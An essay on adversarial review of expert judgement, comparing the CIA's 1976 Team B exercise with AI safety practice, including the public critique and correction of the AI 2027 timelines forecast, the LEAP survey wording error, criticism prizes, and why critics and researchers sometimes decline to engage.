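The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers, scientists and public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work, asked for a rival team. Its chairman wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a competitive analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, objected that the next estimate was already under way and suggested that the board read it first. He also ordered an internal review of the CIA's past work on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, quotes the board's executive secretary, who thought the review was so damning that the CIA could no longer justify refusing. The board read the new estimate, judged it weak and asked again in April 1976.

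By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and Ford was fighting off a challenge from the right of his party for the presidential nomination. Pulcini thinks this explains why Ford gave in. When an aide asked Bush on 26 May to approve a draft of the ground rules, Bush wrote "let her fly!!" on the note.

### Three panels

The CIA easily found specialists for the panels on missile accuracy and air defence, which had narrow, technical questions, but the panel on Soviet strategic objectives was harder to staff. After two other candidates fell through, Bush appointed Richard Pipes as chair. Pipes was a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow through negotiation. He took two names from a CIA list of officers and defence scientists and proposed nine more, of whom the agency rejected two. The ten-member panel included Graham, who had already complained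 about the estimates, and Paul Nitze, a former defence official who opposed the arms talks then under way and was helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for a larger American arsenal.

Accounts differ on who made this selection. Pipes says he made it himself and had never met a member of the advisory board. The Senate committee found that board members took an active role in choosing the three panels. But nobody seems to have tried to balance the objectives panel. When Pipes asked whether he should judge between competing views or argue for one, CIA officials told him that if he disagreed with the official estimate, he should make as strong a case as he could.

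The panels began work in the summer, using the same data as the CIA's own drafters, and had until early November to finish. The accuracy panel concluded that Soviet missiles were more accurate than the agencies believed. In its public report, the Senate committee praised the air-defence panel but did not give the panel's findings.

Team B's objectives panel made the broadest attack, accusing the estimators in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) of "mirror-imaging", or attributing American motives to Soviet leaders. Because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders did too and were building missiles only to deter an attack. The panel blamed this error on a preference for satellite pictures and other technical data over what Soviet officers wrote for each other. It concluded that the Soviet leadership wanted superiority in every kind of force,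 believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose its most acute threat as early as 1980 to 1983.

On 5 November the two sides met at CIA headquarters. The agency sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to argue with generals, professors and former ambassadors. Pipes recalls that one question left the agency's first speaker with his mouth open, unable to reply. A contest this uneven mostly measures seniority, and the Senate committee later criticised the mismatch.

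It is unclear how much Team B changed the official estimate. Pipes was astonished to hear the CIA's team present a revised version in December that matched his views on all essential points, and he suspected that Bush had ordered the changes. Garthoff thinks the direct effect was small, and the Senate committee rejected a press claim that Team B had reversed the estimate. The estimate's text fits Garthoff's view better. The CIA's drafters wrote that the Soviet Union was striving for capabilities that would leave it better off than the United States after a nuclear war, but they did not say that Soviet leaders considered this realistic. All the military intelligence services dissented because they thought the wording too mild. If the CIA had adopted Team B's position, they would have had little reason to dissent. By March 1980 the main text again described rough parity between the two countries.

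### How the claims held up

The accuracy panel's question was the most answerable, and Soviet records now provide the answer. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, held at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land, so a smaller number is better. Before 1976 the agencies estimated this radius at about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles. After the panel challenged the estimate, they resisted for a while and then lowered it to about 400. The true figure was between 650 and 700. The agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and the panel led them to overestimate it further.

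American analysts then made a larger error, for which Team B probably deserves little blame. The Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in late 1977, and the analysts apparently mistook these for a new generation that they did not expect until the 1980s. They estimated a radius of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, who had the test results, used 350 to 400. Garthoff attributes the American error to tests that seemed to go better than expected and does not attribute any of it to Team B's arguments.

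A hundred metres matters a great deal because the targets were American missiles in hardened underground silos. If a warhead destroys a silo by landing within *r* metres, half of all warheads land within *c* metres, and the misses scatter evenly in all directions, the chance that one warhead succeeds is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²). With *r* at 300 metres and two reliable warheads aimed at each silo, the attacker destroys about 86% of the silos if *c* is 250 metres. If *c* is 380 metres, the attacker destroys about 58%, which leaves three times as many missiles for retaliation. In 1981 the agencies reported that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80% of the silos. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991.

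This result shows a problem with judging such exercises by how well people behave. The Senate committee called the technical exchanges "the most rewarding" of the three because both sides had listened and given ground. But on missile accuracy, they had given ground in the wrong direction. The committee couldn't have known this in 1978, and it had deliberately avoided judging who was right. The published praise for the air defence panel is also about its conduct, not whether its conclusions were correct.

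The objectives panel also made specific claims about weapons and budgets. Garthoff compared them with what American officials later learned:

| Subject | The panel's position in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | 500 by 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| SS-16 intercontinental missile | The official forecast of a small programme was too complacent | The Soviet Union deployed none |
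| SS-20 medium-range missile | An upgrade to intercontinental range was a serious concern | No upgrade |
| Military spending | The needs of the civilian economy would not restrain it | Soviet leaders had just slowed its growth and kept it slow for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. He was a retired diplomat writing for the CIA, which is a reason for some caution about his tone but little reason to doubt that there were 235 bombers.

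Some of the panel's reasoning was worse than its numbers. The CIA had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without listening for them, and the panel treated this lack of evidence as a reason to suspect that such a programme existed. That claim had faced no test at all, let alone a severe one in Deborah Mayo's sense (described earlier), because the panel would also have counted evidence of a programme in its favour.

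Soviet leaders' intentions are harder to establish. Senior Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War denied that they had sought the ability to strike first. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that virtually all the interviewees had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Retired officers have a motive to say this, so Podvig looked for corroboration. He found that Soviet leaders had argued over strategy around 1970 and chosen to put their missiles in hardened silos, where enough would survive an attack to retaliate. Garthoff knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war, but accepts that nobody can fully settle the question still.

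### The regular analysts' own errors

The CIA's forecasts for the late 1960s were as wrong as Team B's forecasts for the 1980s, largely because both relied on theories about Soviet motives that nobody had checked. Mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders would behave like American ones, may not be the right name for the CIA's mistake. Its analysts forecast a Soviet force of a few hundred intercontinental missiles when the United States already had plans for more than 1,000, so that assumption would have brought them much closer to the actual number.

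By 1976 the errors had changed from underestimates to overestimates. According to Garthoff, the analysts overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces in every estimate from 1974 to 1986. From 1978 to 1985 even the low end of their range for warhead numbers was too high. They also estimated that Soviet military spending had grown 4 to 5% a year since 1976. In 1982 the CIA's own analysts found that it had grown about 2% a year, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Team B* (2012), calls the exercise the pivot between estimates that were "too cold and then too hot".

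In response to a decade of low forecasts, the advisory board appointed people who would push the estimates up, just as the estimates were becoming too high. A second opinion helps most when its errors are in the opposite direction from those of the first, because some of the errors then cancel out. Here both teams overestimated the Soviet Union, so giving the rivals more weight was likely to make the result worse.

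### The Senate's verdict and the defenders' reply

The Senate committee approved of the idea but disliked how the CIA and the board had carried it out. It thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical intelligence. It also faulted the official estimate for a discussion of Soviet objectives that was "too brief to be useful". But the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and the committee thought this had predetermined the outcome. The panel had also spent much of its time attacking old estimates, when the agreed task was to write an alternative to the current one.

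Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already had a procedure for dissent. He also noted that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA did, which means the CIA's side was hardly dovish.

Pipes also had grounds to complain about the inquiry. Its main author was a recently retired CIA employee, and by Pipes's account the committee had prepared a hostile draft before he learned of it through Graham. The committee softened the text after Pipes, Nitze and Graham sent rebuttals.

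The defenders argued that a rival team is supposed to be one-sided. The board wanted to know why past estimates had been too low, so Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who had disagreed with those estimates. He added that the members of a similar panel in 1962 would have been people who had doubted the "missile gap". The defenders also thought the panel had shown that the estimators neglected Soviet military writing and put serious disagreements in footnotes, where busy readers would miss them. Pipes believed that later estimates were better in every respect, and quoted an official who said that they now routinely included dissenting opinions.

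This is partly true, but Team B can't take all the credit. Pulcini shows that officials had been arguing about the suppression of dissent since the 1960s. In 1973 Colby abolished the office that wrote the estimates, partly to reduce its control over the consensus, and the 1975 estimate already gave more room to disagreement. The agencies did consider making more use of Soviet writings after Team B's criticism, which is probably the panel's best claim to have improved their methods.

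Wallop objected most strongly to the committee's refusal to say who was right. He argued that nobody can judge an estimate without asking whether it is accurate, and Moynihan proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events. They were right to use accuracy as the standard. In 1978 both thought it favoured Team B, the panel they were defending, but the events of the following decade counted against Team B.

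### Faults in the design

Moynihan's defence of one-sided selection works only if the organisation knows which way it is wrong. If it doesn't, it needs rivals on more than one side. In 1976, the State Department's analysts could have been a second rival team. They had dissented from the official estimate because they doubted that Soviet leaders expected a large enough gain in the next ten years to change their behaviour. Their view turned out to be closer to the truth than either the estimate's main text or Team B's report, but nobody gave them a panel, a staff and three months to develop it. Garthoff wishes that the CIA had appointed a more imaginative "Team C".

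The objectives panel was also almost bound to answer yes to the question it had. Team B described its task as finding out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates implied, and ten capable people can make a good case for almost any claim about a secretive government's private intentions. The panel also chose to write about Soviet leaders' aims without assessing their chances of success, which left few ways for later events to discredit its work.

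The exercise leaked to the press while the panels were still at work. The *Boston Globe* described it on 20 October 1976, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page on 26 December. Bush and the board's chairman had both insisted on secrecy, and the Senate committee never found out who leaked it. After that, politicians argued about whose side Team B was on. Pipes complains that not one writer in his large collection of newspaper cuttings asked whether its main conclusion was true. But some members of his panel were also active in the public campaign. Nitze was a founder of the Committee on the Present Danger, Pipes joined its executive committee in early 1977, and nearly thirty of the Committee's members received senior posts at the start of the Reagan administration. The exercise probably helped that campaign far more than it improved the estimates.

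Finally, nobody had decided how to tell which team had done better. Under the plan in a CIA memo on the remaining steps, a panel of senior officials who read the estimates would evaluate the experiment. They could say which document they found more persuasive, but in 1976 they could not know which was more accurate. The organisers could have asked both teams for dated forecasts with probabilities attached, such as how many Backfire bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984. Such forecasts take little effort to write down, and they would have let a later director see whose judgment to trust. They might also have made both teams more careful.

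### Rival teams in AI safety

The CIA's problem is worse at AI companies. The company that wants to release a new model employs the people who decide whether it is safe enough, and outsiders usually see much less of the evidence.

In January 2024, the researcher Evan Hubinger announced an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team's stated task is to question whether the company's evaluations and commitments are sufficient. Because its members are employees, they can work with models and internal results that an outside critic would have to ask for. But Anthropic also hires them, pays them and decides what to do about their findings. Internal criticism can still have value. Colby's review of the CIA's record was also internal, and according to the board secretary it was harsh enough to end the argument. Still, an outsider who hears that an internal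 team was satisfied can't easily tell whether it looked hard.

The internal stress-testing team is also limited to asking whether the company's precautions are enough, so it should catch complacency. People who think the danger is overstated would ask whether the precautions rest on a mistaken theory, and people who want AI development stopped would ask whether the company should be building the models at all. The team could do excellent work without addressing either question.

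The other counterpart was a proposal for a standing red team, a permanent group whose job is to attack its own side's plans and assumptions. It was one response to a 2022 call for project ideas from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. No AI company would have employed the group, so none could have told it to drop a subject. But it would have lacked Anthropic's kind of access, because it would have had no right to see a company's unpublished evidence. And if the Future Fund had paid for it, its members would have depended on a donor whose beliefs and grants were among the obvious things to criticise. The Fund's staff resigned that November, when FTX collapsed.

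## The case for inviting public criticism and correcting errors

A research group can open its work to any critic, whereas partners in a joint study choose each other and an organisation that appoints a rival team chooses its members. The group publishes its model and code, pays people who find mistakes, and answers other objections in public. Nobody has to agree on a test or sign a joint paper, so a critic who thinks the project is worthless can still take part.

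The builders of a model can't know in advance who will notice its errors, and the colleagues they ask for comments tend to share their assumptions. A stranger who has the code can test the model by feeding in absurd values and running it backwards to see whether it fits the past, then post the results for others to check. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the system is working as designed when someone posts a wrong answer at length, other people attack it, and the answer becomes less wrong.

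### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a separate statistical forecast, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". Such a system can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters published their code, about 300 lines, and offered to pay for useful criticism.

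Their simpler method extended a trend METR had measured in models' time horizons. A model has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025 the best public model's horizon was about 15 minutes. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland guessed ten years. They then estimated how quickly the horizon would double, added a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortened the total because they expected AI tools to speed up the research. They were unsure of most of these numbers, so the program drew them at random from plausible ranges, repeated the calculation many times, and reported the spread of dates.

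Their preferred method began with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best human score on it, and then how long AI would take to get from there to real work on large, messy projects.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail. Then its website drew almost a million visitors in a few weeks, and a video about it drew millions of views. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) goes through the forecast and its code piece by piece, and is nearly as long as the forecast's own write-up.

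### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters considered two main ways for the time horizon to grow. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, 45% to "superexponential" growth, and 10% to slower growth. In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

Those two numbers determine when the curve reaches an infinite time horizon. The first *n* doublings take 4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … months, or 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) in total. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A curve that starts in early 2025 therefore reaches an infinite horizon around the end of 2028, however short the horizon was at the start.

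titotal pointed out that the curve would reach infinity on the same date if AI could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach Lifland's ten years from two starting points, counting 2,000 working hours to a year and ignoring any help from AI tools.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
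|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

The weaker AI needs more than 13 extra years if every doubling takes the same amount of time, but only about eight extra months if each doubling is faster than the last. A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond starting point in the forecasters' program. In that test, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035 because of the runs with ordinary growth, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

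The forecasters answered that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the initial doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI gets more capable, a much less capable AI must start with much slower ones. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, because under their rule an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling. Mowshowitz agreed that the model broke with such inputs but thought this mattered little, since nobody had meant to use it for such cases.

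The answer doesn't explain the 10% figure. The forecasters had given no specific reason for it and had not let it vary between runs, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. At 5%, the curve would have taken 90 months to reach infinity instead of 45. METR's 11 data points were too few to settle the matter. titotal fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the curves fitted about equally well. By 2030, one had reached infinity and the other had reached a time horizon of a few months.

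Some of the arguments for the faster curve were also weak. The forecasters had noted that companies used to hold finished models back longer (about seven months for GPT-4, compared with one for Grok 3) and took this as a sign of acceleration. titotal showed that it was evidence against acceleration, because if the older models existed well before release, progress since then has taken longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed and removed the argument.

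### Differences between the write-up and the code

The model had a more serious fault, which titotal found by running it back to 2022. The forecasters assumed that AI tools already made research about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without them, and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The program filled in the values between. For 2022, it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down at the time.

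The team eventually traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant factor, but the code applied that factor to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the published code gave a multiplier of √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The model therefore had AI accelerating its own development much too early.

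The write-up also displayed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the program never used that curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the range that the curve implied. titotal first called this a falsehood, then found that a table in the write-up listed the entered dates. titotal apologised for the word but maintained that the write-up was misleading.

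Finally, the team had shared a graph of rising time horizons and described new AI models as consistent with it, but the graph had not come from the team's forecasting model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland accepted that the graph did not represent a typical run. The team later found a bug in it too, but argued that the new data would have looked even more favourable to early dates if the graph had shown a typical run.

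### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before it was published and replied beneath it within five hours. He listed the mistakes he accepted and announced a $500 award. He also said the objections were not strong enough to move the team's median date significantly, though he later added a note saying they might be.

In December 2025 the team published a much longer reply that addressed titotal's objections one at a time. Fixing the multiplier bug pushed back Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. Fixing all the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few smaller ones the team had found, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Johnson, who never wrote a long public article, also received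 $500.

The forecasters would probably not have found the bug soon without help. More than 100 people had commented on the scenario before publication, and Lifland had revised the forecast in May 2025, before the critique appeared, without noticing the bug. The team admitted that it had not tested the model against past data before publishing and that such a test would have revealed the bug.

The team became more confident in the disputed curve. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview published in August 2026, Lifland said he now gives about a 90% probability to faster-than-exponential growth, up from 45%. His main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so if AI reaches that point, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. titotal finds an infinite horizon hard to make sense of. Even if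 Lifland is right about the end of the curve, we can infer little from that about its shape between 15 minutes and a few months, as the original write-up had acknowledged. Lifland chose the new rate mostly by judging how much harder some tasks are than others, without looking at what date his answers would imply.

They also never agreed on whether such models are worth making. titotal wants strong theory or a good fit to past data before anyone bases life decisions on a model, and recommends plans that will hold up however AI develops. Lifland replied that people can't avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to go to law school needs some idea of whether AI will transform the profession first, he said, and refusing to name a probability only hides the guess. A commenter called JWS objected that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that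 Soviet output would overtake America's. Lifland is right that the student has to guess, but JWS has identified the danger in writing the guess up as a model, because readers may trust it more than its author does.

### The replacement

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on December 31, no longer used RE-Bench and modeled how AI speeds up research in more detail, including diminishing returns. It predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted a smaller speed-up before that point. Readers could change the model's settings on a website and see how the predicted dates changed.

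The AI Futures model soon attracted criticism of its own. In June Lifland had challenged critics to build something better, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offered an alternative with 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33. It also reported that changing a single setting in the AI Futures model could move its forecast for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That setting, which controls how much easier each doubling gets, is the one titotal had singled out, and it still dominated the result.

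The corrections made the model sounder, but they may not have made the forecast more accurate. They moved the date later, and new evidence then moved it earlier again. The milestone is now an "automated coder", which Kokotajlo and colleagues define as the point where a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this returned to mid 2028 within about three months of the new model's release, and a later AI Futures Project update moved the dates slightly earlier. If the automated coder arrives in 2027, the buggy model's forecast will have been closer than the repaired model's. That would be luck rather than a reason to keep the bug, since the next error could just as easily make the forecast less accurate.

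### The quarrel over "bad"

Mowshowitz admired the critique but disliked its title. He argued that even without the word "bad", readers would have known that titotal disagreed strongly, and that people who saw only the headline would think less of *AI 2027* without learning why. The alignment researcher Neel Nanda defended the title. titotal had already discussed the errors with the forecasters in private, so the article was for everyone else. Its main point was that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige, and Nanda did not think gentler wording could have conveyed that.

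Both predictions about readers were plausible. The economist Tyler Cowen shared the article under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles" and took it as proof that people who warn of AI catastrophe should submit their work to peer review. That conclusion was much broader than titotal's, which concerned one forecast. But despite the word "bad", the forecasters fixed the bug, paid titotal and answered the charge directly. They conceded "important limitations and a few outright errors" but denied that these made the model bad. A year later Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's points were good but that the framing was too dismissive of this kind of work.

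Mowshowitz replied to Cowen that the exchange was itself peer review, and better than the traditional kind. It was more thorough than most peer review, since titotal read the code, reran it and drew about a dozen new graphs. But it came two months after publication, and only because the forecast was already famous. The bug would have remained in a forecast with 500 readers. Journal review has many faults, but editors find reviewers even for obscure papers.

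### A percentage that was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey that collects predictions about AI from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the first results in November 2025, originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and completes years of research in days or weeks.

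Survey respondents had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched events, not how likely that scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an analyst who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

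titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Reporting this as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by half.

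Bouchard noticed the problem first but could not persuade the institute, so he passed the argument to titotal, whose reputation and mathematics seemed more likely to convince it. Titotal succeeded, and within three weeks of Bouchard's first post the institute had changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The speed is impressive, but it is worrying that the institute accepted a correct objection only after someone better known made it.

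The new wording corrected the description but could not fix the underlying data. The question came with three and a half pages of scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had answered as if it asked for a probability. Others probably did the same, but nobody can tell how many. An automatically generated summary in the comments under the announcement also still contains the old claim that rapid progress has a 23% chance.

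Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design. He and his colleagues want questions they can score. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Scoring is useful because it can show over several years which groups forecast well. titotal would keep the scoreable questions but first ask the experts directly what they believe.

Karger was also frustrated that critics had focused on one of 18 questions when the report's main findings rested on many. titotal accepted that these findings still held but replied that the question was one of only a handful about AI progress as a whole, and that people quote individual figures. Both were right, and the exchange shows that researchers who invite public criticism risk having an almost entirely correct report become known for its one mistake.

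Bouchard had another complaint, which the institute did not accept. Bouchard thought even the survey's "slow" scenario was very ambitious, and put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below one in 1,000. One of its conditions was that AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. By the time of the AXRP interview, the best models were already succeeding at half of METR's 14-hour software tasks. Those tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and household robots may well lag behind, but odds of 1,000 to 1 against now look far too confident. Bouchard's point about probabilities was still correct, and the institute was right to accept it without adopting Bouchard's forecasts.

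### Prizes and what they reward

Because the forecast kept spreading, titotal spent weeks of spare time on the critique; the bounty was not the motive. The $500 award is poor pay for that much work and is better understood as a public admission that titotal found a problem, which may encourage other critics.

Larger prizes can attract people who would not otherwise have looked. In 2022 effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much alignment research, held a criticism contest. It drew 341 entries, and 31 of them shared $120,000. The judges came largely from the movement. The top prizes went to critiques of the charity evaluator GiveWell's model for comparing charities and Ajeya Cotra's model for forecasting when AI would transform the world. These results show that the contest attracted interest and careful work, but to show that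 it improved decisions, someone would have to trace a changed grant or estimate back to a winning entry.

One objection is that hosts reward criticism they are already comfortable with. Mowshowitz complained at the time that the contest's rules expected critics to accept the movement's framework. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, worried instead that groups resent precise criticism but enjoy sweeping attacks on their whole outlook, because these don't require them to do anything specific.

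Both top prizes went to precise, technical work, so they don't support Alexander's worry. They fit Mowshowitz's complaint better. Someone who finds a fault in GiveWell's arithmetic usually agrees that donors should compare charities that way. The AI Futures Project's bounty worked in much the same way. The team paid titotal for finding errors but rejected nearly everything titotal wrote about the value of such forecasts.

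But the correction was hardly congenial, since it moved Lifland's median date by nine months and came from a critic who had called the model bad. Hosts seem able to reward a hostile critic if they can check the claim themselves. Anyone can check a bug by rerunning the code, but no such test exists for the claim that people should not plan their lives around forecasts at all. Hosts have to rely on their own judgment there, and the critic is disputing that judgment. Judges from outside the movement could reduce this bias, particularly if critics helped choose them. They would still have little to offer people who want AI companies to stop, because those people are not asking anyone to correct a model.

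## The case for confrontation or for working apart

Joint studies, rival teams and bounties for errors are all meant for researchers and critics who want to get the same thing right. Some people on both sides doubt that they share that goal. Critics who think alignment research serves the AI companies may want the field to have less influence, and better forecasts wouldn't achieve that. Researchers who expect a catastrophe within a few years may have more urgent work to do.

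### Why some critics refuse

Having respected critics at its workshops makes a company look open-minded whether or not it changes anything, so some critics would rather not attend. Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower AI development. Karpf agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf thinks technology follows money and that regulation can change where the money goes. Someone who believes this has little reason to help Amodei improve his plan, because they don't think he should be the one making it.

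Critics who do attend may find that the hosts have already settled the terms of the discussion. Salvaggio compares going to a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to sitting through a religious service of someone else's faith. People were friendly, but policy discussions used a vocabulary that believers in such AI had developed over time, and anyone who used other words looked like an outsider. Nobody wanted to discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, whose safety problems led manufacturers to change how they built cars. Attendees would gladly talk about laws to stop a future AI from controlling society, but they treated the question of whether AI companies might control society as "political".

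These are one person's impressions, and some of the technical claims made alongside them now look doubtful. Salvaggio wrote in October 2025 that apparent improvements in AI were often design tricks to win users' trust. Results on METR's longer software tasks have since made that hard to believe, and researchers can reasonably decline to debate it again at every meeting. The complaint about the agenda still stands, though, because someone could accept every forecast in *AI 2027* and still want to talk about corporate power. Salvaggio doesn't recommend staying away, and accepts that believers and sceptics have to work together and that officials have little time for lectures on vocabulary.

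Money makes critics more suspicious. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, observes that Anthropic's stock market debut made many of its employees very rich and that a good number of them are effective altruists. Effective altruists already fund much alignment research, so a critic who accepts a fellowship from the field may increasingly be living on money from shares in a company they criticise. They might stay honest, but their readers couldn't easily tell.

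The strongest reason for refusing discussion is that companies respond to laws, lawsuits and lost customers, and seminars bring none of these. This is a good reason to doubt that discussion will change a company's strategy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can change a research group's mind. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates even though their critic titotal had no power over them.

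### Why some researchers do not answer

The consciousness researchers' joint study took seven years. Anyone who expects AI to automate its own development within two or three years can't wait for a similar study in alignment. This is a fair objection to long projects but a weak reason not to answer critics at all, since Lifland replied to titotal within five hours.

Hostile critics also take up attention. In *Denis Drescher's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Drescher likens insults on social media to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with requests until it can do nothing else. Whenever anyone said something false and unkind about effective altruism, Drescher would spend hours mentally composing corrections instead of thinking about anything useful. Refuting a false claim takes far longer than the minute an attacker needs to make it up.

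Answering a charge can also spread it. When the Trump administration's AI adviser accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its competitors. 404 Media headlined its report *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. People who read only the headline learned about the accusation and the denial but not the study, so the adviser's charge was publicized a second time.

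But a research group that ignored all rude critics would have missed the bug in the *AI 2027* model, which was reported in an article with "bad" in its title. A better rule is to answer claims that a third party can check and ignore the insults, so that attackers get a reply only when they bring something useful. This rule gives no reason to talk to critics whose objections are moral or political, and researchers would need some other reason to do so.

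### Campaigners who think hedging loses

Some campaigners share the researchers' fears but think researchers explain them badly. They say most people will give the subject only a minute or two, so the first message has to be short and frightening, and the details can follow once voters and politicians are paying attention. They think researchers wasted a good slogan, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, by replying with scenarios in which things turn out well.

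They are probably right about the minute or two, but a message that short doesn't have to be exaggerated. A campaigner can say in one accurate sentence that the heads of AI companies admit their products might destroy humanity. The plan also needs people who have won an audience with a simple claim to qualify it later, when they may lose that audience by doing so. Researchers who exaggerate in public will also, on average, have a worse forecasting record, which would give politicians less reason to listen to the details when they came.

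### Four ways of treating an opponent

The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is useful for comparing these choices. AI safety includes alignment research and work on making systems reliable and hard to misuse. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, states the ethics side's complaint in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has worried too much about eventual catastrophe and too little about harm from existing products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

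Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which the two fields treat each other:

| Mode | What people do | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence counts | Personal attacks, hardened positions, newcomers who stay away |
| Disengagement | Decline to discuss the dispute, often in the name of neutrality | Less friction for a while | Caricatures survive, and so do the disagreements about power |
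| Compartmentalised coexistence | Share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas | Visibility and coalitions | Problems that fall between the fields get lost, and each field reinvents the other's ideas |
| Critical bridging | Map the disagreement and work together where they can | Shared tests, standards and definitions of problems | Often impractical, and compromise can weaken the demands of both sides |

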